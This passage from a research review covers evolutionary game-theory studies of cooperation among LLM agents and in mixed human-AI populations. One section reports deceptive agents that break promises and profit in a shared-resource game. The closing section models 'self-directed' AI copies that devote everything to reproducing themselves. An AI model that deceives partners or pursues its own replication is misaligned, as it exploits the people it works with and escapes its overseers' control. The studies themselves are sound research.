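Another limitation is that agents in the Moran simulations pass on an attitude, such as the instruction to be aggressive, rather than the program that won. Willis and colleagues chose this because they wanted to study the typical effect of a prompt, and letting individual programs spread would have added a second kind of selection. But if people could copy programs, the best aggressive program would matter more than the average one. In these simulations, the results of an aggressive program that did very well against cooperators would be averaged with those of 24 weaker ones.

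The simulations also can't show how common aggression would be in practice, since the researchers decide how many agents start with an instruction to be aggressive. Neutral agents are the closest to a model with no instruction either way, and they nearly always cooperated with each other in the original experiment. Results may also depend on the exact word in the prompt, so Willis and colleagues use four synonyms for each attitude in their later study.

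Because there is no mutation, an attitude that disappears never comes back, and the starting mix has a lasting effect. Rare mutations would change this. With the payoffs for ChatGPT-4o's plain prompt and only aggressive and cooperative agents, a single cooperator among 11 aggressors would take over about 8.6% of the time, slightly more often than the 8.3% expected from luck alone. A single aggressor among 11 cooperators would take over only 2.8% of the time. If agents rarely switched attitude at random, equally often in both directions, the population would spend about three quarters of its time all cooperative, whatever its starting mix.

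Mutation can also produce behaviour that no researcher thought to include. Payne and Alloui-Cros used the term for putting a random player back into the population in each phase, but this only reintroduced a familiar strategy. The method in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* is closer to biological mutation, because a model rewrites the system prompts of successful agents to make new agents. In one version of the market, agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced and lost nothing for wrong answers. Over 25 rounds, their arithmetic accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the prompts that kept answers short also stopped the model from working through the problem. The agents didn't know the payment rule, so they could not have planned this.

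That experiment also had a control condition, in which the simulation replaced agents at random. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%, which could be chance but could also mean that the model tends to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. A version of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with mutated prompts would need the same control, because cooperation might rise from the way the model rewrites prompts even if cooperative agents earned no higher payoffs.

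Finally, matches of 1,000 rounds favour reciprocal strategies, whereas defectors took over when Payne and Alloui-Cros's matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average. Neither the original experiment nor its two extensions varied match length, so they don't show how short matches would have to be for the aggressive programs to gain the advantage.

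## Group dilemmas and selection by imitation

In a two-player game, answering defection with defection hurts only the defector, but in a larger group it also hurts everyone who has kept cooperating. Anonymity makes this worse, because players who know only how many others cooperated cannot single out the defectors. They can keep cooperating as long as most of the group does, which lets a few defectors exploit the rest, or they can stop at the first defection, which lets one selfish player or one mistake end cooperation for everybody.

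### Three group games

Willis and colleagues used three games of this kind in their study of hundreds of agents. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and after each round the players learn how many others cooperated but not which ones.

In the public goods game, each player either cooperates by paying 1 unit into a fund or defects by keeping it. The fund is doubled and shared equally among all *n* players. If *c* players cooperate, each cooperator gets 2*c*/*n* and each defector gets 2*c*/*n* + 1. Everyone gets 2 if all cooperate and 1 if nobody does. In a group of 4, a player gets back 0.5 of the unit they pay in, so defecting gains them 0.5. In a group of 64, they get back about 0.03, so defecting gains them about 0.97.

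In the collective-risk game, every player receives 2 if at least half the group cooperates and nothing otherwise. Defectors keep an extra 1 in either case. Within a round, a player therefore gains by cooperating only if that brings the group up to the threshold, and the group's total payoff is highest when exactly half its members cooperate.

In the common-pool game, *n* players harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest. From a stock of size *S*, each cooperator takes *S*/(2*n*) and each defector takes *S*/*n*. If a fraction *s* of the maximum stock remains after the harvest, it grows to *s* + 2*s*(1 − *s*), capped at 1. A full stock recovers completely if everyone cooperates, because half of it remains, but it is permanently depleted if everyone defects. The stock lasts indefinitely only if more than two thirds of the players cooperate.

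Group size also strongly affects the gain from defecting. Among three unconditional cooperators, a player earns about 15% more over 20 rounds by always defecting than by cooperating, because the shrinking stock cancels most of the gain. Among 63 unconditional cooperators, the defector earns about 97% more, because one player's larger harvest barely affects the stock.

### Imitation in groups of 4 and 64

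Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one for each game, 9,216 in all. As in the two-player studies, the models then translated their strategies into code.

In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, each of the 512 users plays four games per generation in randomly formed groups, and users then copy one another's model and attitude by Fermi imitation. Both traits also have a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Each run lasts 2,000 generations, and there are 100 runs for each game and group size. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations, with welfare as a percentage of the range between the worst and best possible totals. The last column follows from the payoffs.

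| Game | Players per group | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare | Welfare if everyone defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | 0% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | 14% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | 24% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | 0% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | 0% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies dominate all three games. The collective-risk result of 23% is slightly worse than what the players would get if nobody ever cooperated, even though it looks like the mildest failure of the three. Universal defection scores well above zero in that game because the worst possible outcome is to fall one cooperator short of the threshold.

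Like some of the "aggressive" programs in the two-player studies, a "selfish" strategy can still cooperate. Gemini's selfish strategies often open with cooperation, and even groups made up entirely of them do fairly well in the public goods game. In the common-pool game with groups of four, selfish Gemini users made up 41% of the population and welfare was 91%. When Willis and colleagues raised the selection strength from 1 to 4, selfish Gemini users grew to 87% and welfare rose to 94%. GPT's selfish strategies are much more harmful. Public goods groups in which a large majority used them earned close to the minimum. Selfish GPT strategies made up 65% of users in the public goods game with groups of 64 and 80% in the collective-risk game.

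### How small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. With four players, some groups contain only users with the collective attitude by chance. If those groups earn much more than the others, users in other groups copy their members, even though collective users earn less than selfish users within a mixed group.

This works only if strategies react to one another. Suppose every player in the public goods game either always cooperates or always defects. Both types meet the same mix of companions on average, and a defector earns 1 − 2/*n* more than a cooperator in every round. Defection then spreads in groups of 4 and in groups of 64, though more slowly in groups of 4.

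Conditional strategies can make cooperation worthwhile. In the public goods game, Gemini's typical collective strategy was close to cooperating only if all three companions had cooperated in the previous round. Suppose some users follow that rule, starting with cooperation, and the rest always defect. In a group of four rule-followers, each earns 40 over 20 rounds, while a member who always defected instead would earn 21.5. In any other group, cooperation ends after the first round, and a rule-follower earns 0.5 less than by always defecting. The rule is therefore worth following if the chance that all three companions follow it is above 2.6%. That requires about 30% of the population to follow the rule. In groups of 64, all 63 companions must follow it, and the required share rises to about 95%.

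Small groups seem to slow the loss of the collective attitude in the public goods game more than they reverse it. As selection strength rose from 0.25 to 1 to 4, the share of collective users in four-player games fell from 53% to 40% to 18%, and welfare fell from 71% to 65% to 49%. If collective users earned more on average, stronger selection should have increased their share.

In the collective-risk game, small groups protect the collective attitude even less, because collective strategies cooperate more than the threshold requires. If all four players cooperate, one can defect and earn 3 instead of 2 while the group still meets the threshold. Selfish users therefore spread, but welfare stays fairly high because a group needs only two cooperators.

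The comparison between groups of 4 and 64 also changes the return on one's own contribution, which shrinks as the group grows because the public fund always doubles. Multiplying the fund by 32 in groups of 64 would restore the return of 0.5 that players get in groups of 4, and would show how much of the collapse comes from group size alone.

### Contributing whatever the risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play 3,950 collective-risk games, choosing each move during play instead of writing a strategy in advance. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone sees what each player has paid. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose what they have left with probability *p*.

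Reaching the target exactly costs an average of 20 per player, the fair share, and leaves each with an average of 20. If nobody pays anything, each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*), so reaching the target is worthwhile only when *p* is above 50%. Even then, everyone paying nothing remains an equilibrium, because no player can reach 120 alone.

The table describes games in which six copies of a model played one another. The last two columns are averages over eleven risk levels from 0% to 100%. The best possible average payoff over these levels is 25.5.

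| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk when told only its own payoff matters | Games reaching the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models paid at zero risk, when paying benefits nobody. Every model except Grok paid about the fair share at every positive risk level. Human groups in the original experiment, by contrast, reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

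The basic prompt may have encouraged these contributions, since its wording was that the group "must" reach the target and it never included the player's own goal. Neutral wording alone changed little. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk, but both still paid about 20 at a risk of 10%. With this addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. A very risk-averse player might reasonably pay 20 at 10% risk, but risk aversion cannot explain paying at zero risk.

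In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified whether reaching the target or contributing nothing gave the higher average payoff. Their answers changed with the risk but their contributions hardly did, so the problem was not simply a failure to understand the payoffs.

Qwen's players usually missed the target because they each paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and then almost all paid nothing in the last, which left the pool 12 short. Grok's players kept paying long after the pool had reached the target.

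Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five scripted partners. If the partners never pay, the model can't reach the target alone, and if they always pay 4, they reach it without the model. The best response in both cases is to pay nothing, but no model did so consistently. The models played perfectly in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the fair share was also the best response.

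Some of these payments are excusable, because a player who doesn't know its partners follow a script may pay early to learn how they behave. Payments after the outcome is certain are harder to justify. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid little or nothing at that stage. With partners who always paid 4, Qwen wasted another 8.1 units per game and Grok another 16.2. Some of this waste may come from arithmetic errors, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

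### Selection within one group and across several

Within a single group, a player who contributes less has a higher expected payoff. Let *q* be the chance that the savings survive, which is 1 if the pool reaches the target and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. A player who contributes *x* expects *q*(40 − *x*), and one who contributes *y* expects *q*(40 − *y*). They share the same pool and the same risk, so *q* is the same for both, and the first player expects *q*(*y* − *x*) more than the second. The lower contributor expects more even if its low contribution makes the group miss the target, unless missing the target makes the loss certain, in which case both get nothing.

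Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to simulate Fermi imitation in populations of 6 and 30, with six players in every game. As in α-Rank, they assumed that new models appear rarely and calculated how much time the population would spend using each one. In a population of six, Qwen was used most at every risk level tested. At 90% risk, the selected populations would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if someone picked a model at random. In a population of 30, Gemini was used most at risks of 50% and 90%, and its groups always reached the target.

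One Qwen player entering a population of Gemini players shows why. At 90% risk, Qwen earns 9.52 on average beside five Gemini players, who earn 9.16 each. A group of six Gemini players earns 20 each. In a population of six, there is only one group, so the only comparison is between 9.52 and 9.16, and Qwen looks slightly better. In a population of 30, each Gemini player has a 5/29 chance of sharing a game with the Qwen player. A Gemini player's average payoff is therefore

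20 − (5/29) × (20 − 9.16) = 18.1,

well above Qwen's 9.52. Qwen's chance of taking over is 26% in the population of six, where a neutral newcomer would have 17%, and practically zero in the population of 30.

Even one extra player can be enough. In a population of seven, a Gemini player misses the Qwen player one time in six and averages 11.0, which is above 9.52. In the full simulation, with all five models, Gemini came first in populations of seven or more at 90% risk and eight or more at 50%.

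At 10% risk, where missing the target costs little, Qwen also won in the larger population. Players earned 19.98 each in Gemini groups and 19.49 each in Qwen groups, so Gemini had little group advantage to protect it. Both amounts were far below the 36 that players would expect from paying nothing.

Selection in the larger population therefore favoured a model that nearly always contributed the fair share, rather than one that adapted to the risk. Doing so happens to give the best group outcome when the risk is above 50%. The winner also depends on which models are included. Without Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna wins in the population of 30 at risks of 50% and 90%, although its groups reach the target only 75% to 80% of the time.

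### Group size and population size

Group size is the number of players in one game, and population size is the number of agents who can copy one another. Increasing them can have opposite effects on cooperation. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), "group size" means population size, because the agents always meet in pairs.

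| Study | Players per game | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | 4 or 64 | 512 |
| Huynh and colleagues | 6 | mainly 6 or 30 |
| Flint and colleagues | 2 | from 2 to about 10,000 |

When one group makes up the whole population, cooperators always play with the defector, and everyone compares payoffs with members of the same group. If the population grows while the group size stays fixed, cooperators can sometimes meet without the defector. Increasing the group size removes that chance and makes randomly formed groups more alike. If half the population has a collective attitude, one in 16 groups of four contains only collective users, whereas a group of 64 almost never does.

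Flint and colleagues studied a game with no conflict of interest, in which two agents each choose one of two words and score if they match. Larger populations made the result more predictable. Above some size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word, sometimes one that individual agents initially disfavoured. This shows that population size can change what a collection of identical models does, but it doesn't show whether size makes them more cooperative.

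### Reputation across generations

Reputation lets players single out defectors even if they never meet the same partner twice. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied reputation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all now old models.

In their Donor Game, 12 copies of one model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round, the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. The pairings avoid repeat meetings, so a donor can't expect the same agent to return the favour. Donors see how much the recipient last gave and to whom, how much that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

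In the standard theory, helping only those who have helped others keeps out free riders if *qb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit of a gift, *c* is its cost and *q* is the chance of knowing the recipient's record. If a gift is worth twice its cost, *q* must be above one half. But a donor who rightly refuses a stingy recipient then looks stingy too, unless others know how that recipient had behaved.

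Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each model, with ten generations per run. After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and then wrote their own strategies. On average, only Claude's populations became more cooperative. GPT-4o's became less generous in every run, while Gemini's sometimes improved and then declined sharply.

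Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In the three successes, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources. In the two failures, it gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation cannot grow if it starts below some threshold, as was true of Tit for Tat among defectors, but five runs are too few to establish this.

Longer histories helped, as Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared when donors could see only one step back. Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish a recipient by spending units to take away twice as many. Claude's populations used this option in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer with it, while Gemini's used it in 14.29% and became poorer. The ability to punish individuals can therefore support cooperation, but only if agents rarely need to use it.

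### Messages and deceptive agents

Talking might also help agents identify cooperators. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested this with Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight Google model. Each agent had private instructions to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive, and each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. Agents played 30 rounds, either in silence or with one short message per round.

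In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, messages helped cooperators. Neutral agents almost always kept their promises to cooperate, so their partners could treat an unexpected defection as an accident and forgive it. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues put the average payoffs into the replicator equation and repeated the analysis on 2,000 resamples of the data. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the resamples and an all-deceptive one in 26%. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and an all-benevolent population was stable in 70%. But the benevolent agents' advantage was tiny. They earned 2.34 a round against a neutral partner, while another neutral agent earned 2.33.

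Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game. In each round, each agent either harvests apples or cleans up waste, and cleaning earns nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two agents must clean to keep it from building up. Too much waste reduces the harvest, which the harvesters share equally.

| Payoff per round | without messages | with messages |
|---|---|---|
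| Deceptive agent among three benevolent ones | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each of its three benevolent companions | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Neutral agent among three benevolent ones | 4.03 | 1.50 |
| Each of its three benevolent companions | 1.72 | 2.39 |

The deceptive agent promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. Its companions cleaned more when they could exchange messages, which left more apples for the deceiver. They could not withhold the benefits of cleaning from the deceiver alone, because everyone shares a clean environment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a deceived player can defect against the liar.

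Communication doesn't help every self-interested agent. Messages helped one that was willing to lie but made a neutral newcomer much less successful. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not apply the replicator equation to the four-player game, so they don't show what mixture would survive in the long run. But deception would spread if agents copied the highest earner in their own group.

### Why some populations stay cooperative

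The number of groups cannot by itself explain why Gemini's fair-share play survived in a population of 30. Those players fill only five groups of six, while cooperation collapsed among Willis and colleagues' 512 users, who fill eight groups of 64. A likelier explanation is how much the free rider itself loses. At 90% risk, a Qwen player beside five Gemini players saves about 2 units by skipping its last payment, but often makes the whole group lose, itself included. Its expected payoff is 9.52, compared with 20 if it had paid its fair share. In the public goods game with 64 players, a defector saves 1 unit and loses only 0.03 of its own return in that round.

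Cooperation also seems to do better when players can act against a particular defector. In the games run by Huynh and colleagues, everyone could see who had paid too little, but they couldn't punish only that player, because paying less in response would have hurt the whole group. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues designed a common-pool game in which agents can pay to punish a named individual and vote on a rule for how much to harvest. Agents also learn how others have behaved and how well they did, but they aren't told how actions determine payoffs and must work that out from experience. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation with different models, though some models sustain it better than others.

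The same value of β can mean stronger selection in one study than in another, because its effect depends on the size of the payoffs. Willis and colleagues set β to 1 with payoffs that run only from 0 to 1, so copying is never close to certain. Huynh and colleagues also set β to 1, but their payoffs run up to 40, and the gap of 8.6 between Gemini and a lone Qwen player makes copying almost certain. At 90% risk, raising β to 10 cut the success of their population of six from 47% to 1% but left their population of 30 at 100%. Strong selection can therefore speed up a collapse or protect a cooperative population, depending on who plays whom.

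Whether selection acts on individuals or groups also matters. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others in which agents' prompts evolved toward defection under selection between individuals but stayed prosocial under selection between groups. This is a stronger form of group selection than the one in Willis and colleagues' simulation, where users copy individuals and a group's success affects selection only through its members' payoffs.

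The studies also differ in where new strategies come from. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, they come from a fixed collection, and random changes keep reintroducing the selfish attitude. In the Donor Game, a model writes them after reading the survivors' advice. In the most successful Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors, while in the corresponding GPT-4o run they were often less generous. The way each model rewrites advice could therefore have changed cooperation even without selection, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. Their experiment had no control with random replacement like the one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

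## Mathematical models of mixed human and AI populations

The group games above had only AI players, but mixed populations also include people. Modellers usually assume that the people compare payoffs and copy one another, most often by Fermi imitation, while AI agents make up a fixed share of the population and follow a rule their designers wrote in advance. The modellers then ask which rule makes the people most cooperative. García and Traulsen distinguish explaining how selfish learners come to cooperate from designing an agent that cooperates well with others. Most mixed-population models address the design problem, but modellers judge the AI by how the people around it end up behaving. Because the people are also modelled mathematically, the results show what would happen if humans did learn by imitation.

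### Helping everyone or only cooperators

The donation game is a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cooperates gives up *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*, and a player who defects gives up nothing. Suppose everyone meets at random, plays once, and has a probability *a* of meeting an AI.

An AI that helps everyone gives *b* to cooperators and defectors alike. Cooperators still pay *c* in every meeting and get nothing extra for it, so they earn *c* less than defectors however many AI agents there are. An AI that helps only cooperators gives them an average of *ab* that defectors don't get. The payoff difference between cooperating and defecting is then

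*ab* − *c*.

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, cooperators earn more than defectors when *a* exceeds one quarter and the AI helps only cooperators. If 40% of the population is AI and half the people cooperate, a cooperator earns 1.8 on average whether the AI helps everyone or only cooperators. A defector earns 2.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The condition *ab* > *c* has the same form as the reputation condition *qb* > *c* from the Donor Game, with the chance of meeting a discriminating AI (*a*) replacing the chance of knowing someone's record (*q*).

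### When people can also copy the AI

The calculation changes if people learn from AI agents as well as from each other. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda et al., 2023) models 100 people and a varying number of AI agents playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. At each step, one person looks at a randomly chosen player, human or AI, and may copy that player's move, with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Samaritan AI always cooperates, while Discriminatory AI cooperates only with cooperators, whom it identifies perfectly.

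Samaritan AI now has an effect even though it leaves the payoff difference unchanged, because it gives defectors more cooperators to copy, and those cooperators never switch to defection. Discriminatory AI treats each person as that person treats others, so defectors see it only defect. It therefore gives them no cooperators to copy and can change behaviour only through payoffs.

Booker and colleagues found that Samaritan AI produces more cooperation when selection is weak and Discriminatory AI produces more when selection is strong. Their formulas give the size of the difference. For *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the table gives the number of AI agents at which the 100 people would spend more time cooperating than defecting, if they rarely tried a new strategy on their own.

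| Selection strength β | Chance of copying a player who earns 1 less | Samaritan AIs needed | Discriminatory AIs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 3 | 35 |
| 1 | 27% | 59 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 830,000 | 35 |

When selection strength (β) is 0.1, people copy each other almost at random, so a few Samaritan AIs, which always cooperate, are enough to shift the population towards cooperation. When β is 10, almost nobody copies a player who is doing worse, so Samaritan AIs have almost no effect. The number of Discriminatory AIs needed stays at 35 because selection strength doesn't change which move has the higher payoff. It does change how strongly people respond to the difference in payoffs. With exactly 35 Discriminatory AIs, people cooperate 54% of the time at β = 0.1 and 81% at β = 1.

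In a very large population, everyone ends up cooperating once the share of Samaritan AIs exceeds 1 − e^(−βc), which is 10% at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 1. Below that threshold, the population settles on a mix of cooperators and defectors. For example, about 19% of people cooperate at β = 1 when one quarter of the population is Samaritan AIs. Booker and colleagues also give a simplified threshold that falls as β rises, but it doesn't follow from their full formula.

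In a population of 100, chance can lead such a mixture to universal cooperation. People can't leave that state by imitation, since no defector is left to copy. The calculation behind the table treats universal defection as equally permanent, but a defector can always copy a Samaritan AI. The calculation therefore underestimates the effect of Samaritan AI in the very long run, although under strong selection escaping defection would take too long to happen in practice.

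*Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, reports the same ranking. It adds that when people can tell AI from humans, cooperation rises if they ignore the AI's payoff. Booker and colleagues' equation for large populations suggests why. At β = 10, in a population that is one quarter Samaritan AI, almost nobody cooperates if people judge AI and human role models alike, but about 17% cooperate if people ignore the AI's payoff and copy it half the time.

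Whether Samaritan or Discriminatory AI is better therefore depends on β, which nobody has measured for a real society. In Booker and colleagues' equations, β sets how much payoffs influence people's choices, not how often people reconsider them, although the paper describes a society with low β as slow-moving and resistant to change.

### People can offset what the AI does

*Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that cooperate with a fixed probability with any partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if people copy only other people, they still all end up defecting. If people can also copy the agents, then, as with Samaritan AI, cooperative agents help when imitation is weak but make little difference when it is strong.

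The results are less intuitive in the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other cleared it, but clearing it alone is better than staying stuck. In Guo and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and when only one player cooperates, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets 0.5. Cooperating and defecting have the same average payoff when five sevenths of all players (about 71%) cooperate, which is also the share of people who cooperate without AI.

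If the population has two agents that always defect for every five people, all the people cooperate, so the share of the whole population that cooperates is again five sevenths, or about 71%. If it instead has five agents that always cooperate for every two people, none of the people cooperate. Total cooperation is the same in both cases, so the people are only making up for the cooperation the agents don't provide. Guo and colleagues conclude that defecting agents promote human cooperation in this game, which is true of the rate among people but not of the total.

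In the Stag Hunt, people follow the agents' example. With Guo and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating is the better choice when more than a third of players cooperate. People end up cooperating from any starting point if agents that always cooperate make up a third of the population, and everyone ends up defecting if agents that always defect make up two thirds. The agents' position in a network can matter as much as their number. In a network where a few members have far more connections than the rest, ten agents in the best-connected places had a large effect on human cooperation in some games, while ten in random places had almost none.

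Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *The art of compensation*, found similar offsetting in a one-round collective-risk game. Each member of a group of six starts with 1 unit and can contribute 0.1. If fewer than three contribute, everyone loses what they have left with probability *r*. Two, three or four members are artificial agents that contribute with probability *p*, and the others come from a population of 100 people who copy by Fermi imitation with β = 2. When *r* is high, people contribute if the agents rarely do and stop if the agents usually do. In groups with three agents, success is lower at intermediate values of *p* than when the agents contribute either rarely or nearly always, apparently because people stop contributing before *p* is high enough to make up for it.

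With four agents and two people, the people never contribute, whatever *p* and *r* are, because the equations assume that the agents in a group either all contribute or all refuse. If all four contribute, the group succeeds without the people, and if none do, two people can't reach the target. If the agents decided independently with *p* = 0.5, exactly two of the four would contribute 37.5% of the time, leaving the group one contribution short if neither person contributed. At a risk of 90%, if one person didn't contribute, the other's contribution would be worth about 0.34 on average and cost 0.1. This result may therefore not apply to real AI agents that make separate decisions.

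Terrucha and colleagues also show that the effect of AI agents on a team's success depends on whether they replace people or are added to the team. When the risk is high, success falls sharply if agents that rarely contribute replace four of six people. Adding the same four agents to a team of two people cannot reduce success, because two people could never reach the target alone. If a team could already reach the target without AI, adding agents improves success mainly when the risk is low and people would otherwise not contribute. At high risk, it leaves success unchanged or lowers it.

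Cooperative agents don't always make people contribute less. The preprint *The art of compensation* (Terrucha et al., 2022) compared targets of one, three and five contributors. With a target of five, adding several cooperative agents increased human contributions because it brought the target within reach.

### Networks and unequal roles

If people meet only their neighbours, cooperators can cluster together and need less help from AI. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, placed bots at random in a network where every member has *k* neighbours. Their bots that reward cooperation and punish defection are in effect Discriminatory AI. People copy only other people, and selection is very weak. Cooperation becomes more common than defection when the share of bots exceeds

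((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, this is zero for four neighbours, 17% for ten and 24% for a hundred. As the number of neighbours grows, it approaches *c*/*b*, the one quarter from the donation-game calculation.

Even neutral bots, which give nothing to anyone, can help by separating cooperators from defectors, but more of them are needed. With ten neighbours, the threshold is 67%. But in simulations of networks with 800 members, each with four neighbours, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network and then declined. With too many bots, people have few human neighbours, so cooperators can't form clusters and defectors have fewer cooperators to copy.

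Roles can also matter. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu et al., 2026) uses the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a receiver a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. Proposers offer either 50% or 10%. Lenient receivers accept either offer, while strict receivers accept only 50%. There are 100 people in each role, and they copy only players in their own role, whether human or AI.

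A generous AI proposer pays strict and lenient receivers the same, so it gives them no reason to be strict, whereas a strict AI receiver makes low offers less profitable. Under weak selection (β = 0.1), a single strict AI receiver led both human populations, proposers and receivers, to fairness, while a single generous AI proposer made the human proposers fair but only some of the human receivers strict. A Discriminatory AI proposer, which offers half only to receivers who would reject anything less, did better than either, especially under strong selection, because it rewards strictness directly.

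Song and colleagues report that under very strong selection (β = 100), about 58 strict AI receivers are enough for full fairness. This is hard to reconcile with their payoffs. If all 100 human receivers are lenient, a low offer to a mixed group of 158 receivers earns 0.9 × 100/158 = 0.57 on average, and a fair offer earns 0.50. With selection that strong, almost no proposer would switch to the fair offer. Low offers earn less than fair ones only when there are more than 80 strict AI receivers.

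### Mistakes, costs and the choice of AI

Discriminatory AI has to know what a person will do before that person acts, since the game lasts one round and both players move at once. Suppose its prediction is right with probability *q*. It then helps cooperators with probability *q* and defectors with probability 1 − *q*, and the payoff difference becomes

*ab*(2*q* − 1) − *c*.

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the share of AI needed rises from 25% with perfect prediction to 31% at 90% accuracy and 50% at 75%. At 62.5% accuracy or below, no share of AI is enough. Samaritan AI doesn't need to predict anything, a practical advantage that the comparison under perfect prediction omits. Reputation could supply some of the missing information. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) studies artificial agents in populations where cooperation depends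 on reputation.

Another assumption is that the AI has no interests of its own. It keeps helping at a loss, and someone has to bear that loss. Terrucha and colleagues acknowledged in their preprint that cost-free artificial cooperation might not be realistic. An AI agent usually acts for a user or a company, who may prefer an agent that earns more.

The share of each kind of AI might therefore change with its results. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, users copy the AI set-ups of users with higher payoffs. If users did this in the donation game, Samaritan AI would disappear. An agent that always defects would save its user *c* in every meeting and receive just as much help, because nobody withholds help from defectors.

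Discriminatory AI would be more durable if it also recognised defecting agents. When everyone else cooperates, a user who switches to a defecting agent saves *c* but loses *ab*, so switching lowers the user's payoff when *ab* > *c*, the same condition as for people. In a population of defectors, Discriminatory AIs would help only one another, so they could spread from a small initial share of the population. Both results depend on the AIs recognising defecting agents accurately.

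The models also tend to assume that people treat AI partners as they treat human ones. Experiments often find that people cooperate less with machines. However, in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a study with 1,152 participants, people cooperated with fair agents as much as with humans, but did not cooperate as much with selfish or unconditionally cooperative agents.

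### When the AI adapts too

People and AI already adapt to each other in some games. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) gives the example of Go, where professional players came to regard an unexpected move by AlphaGo as an important innovation. Researchers later trained an AI to find weaknesses in top Go programs and taught amateurs to use those weaknesses to beat the programs.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models this kind of mutual change over generations. "Aligned" copies of an AI spend some of their resources on helping humans, while "self-directed" copies spend everything on reproducing. Helping humans in general gives aligned copies no advantage, because a healthier human population benefits every AI lineage, including those that contributed nothing. Samaritan AI has the same weakness in the donation game, with the roles reversed. Selection favours alignment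 only if humans give something back specifically to the AI that helped them.

In the model, humans do this by restoring AI systems after failures. Copies of one system share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all. Suppose that in a normal period each self-directed copy leaves three copies and each aligned copy leaves two. One period in five brings a failure, after which people restore every aligned copy and no self-directed ones. (These numbers are only an illustration.) A lineage with no aligned copies dies out at the first failure. One with only aligned copies grows by a factor of 2^0.8 = 1.74 per period in the long run. A lineage that is 60% aligned grows by

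2.4^0.8 × 0.6^0.2 = 1.82,

which is the highest rate possible. Selection therefore favours a mixture, with alignment as a kind of insurance.

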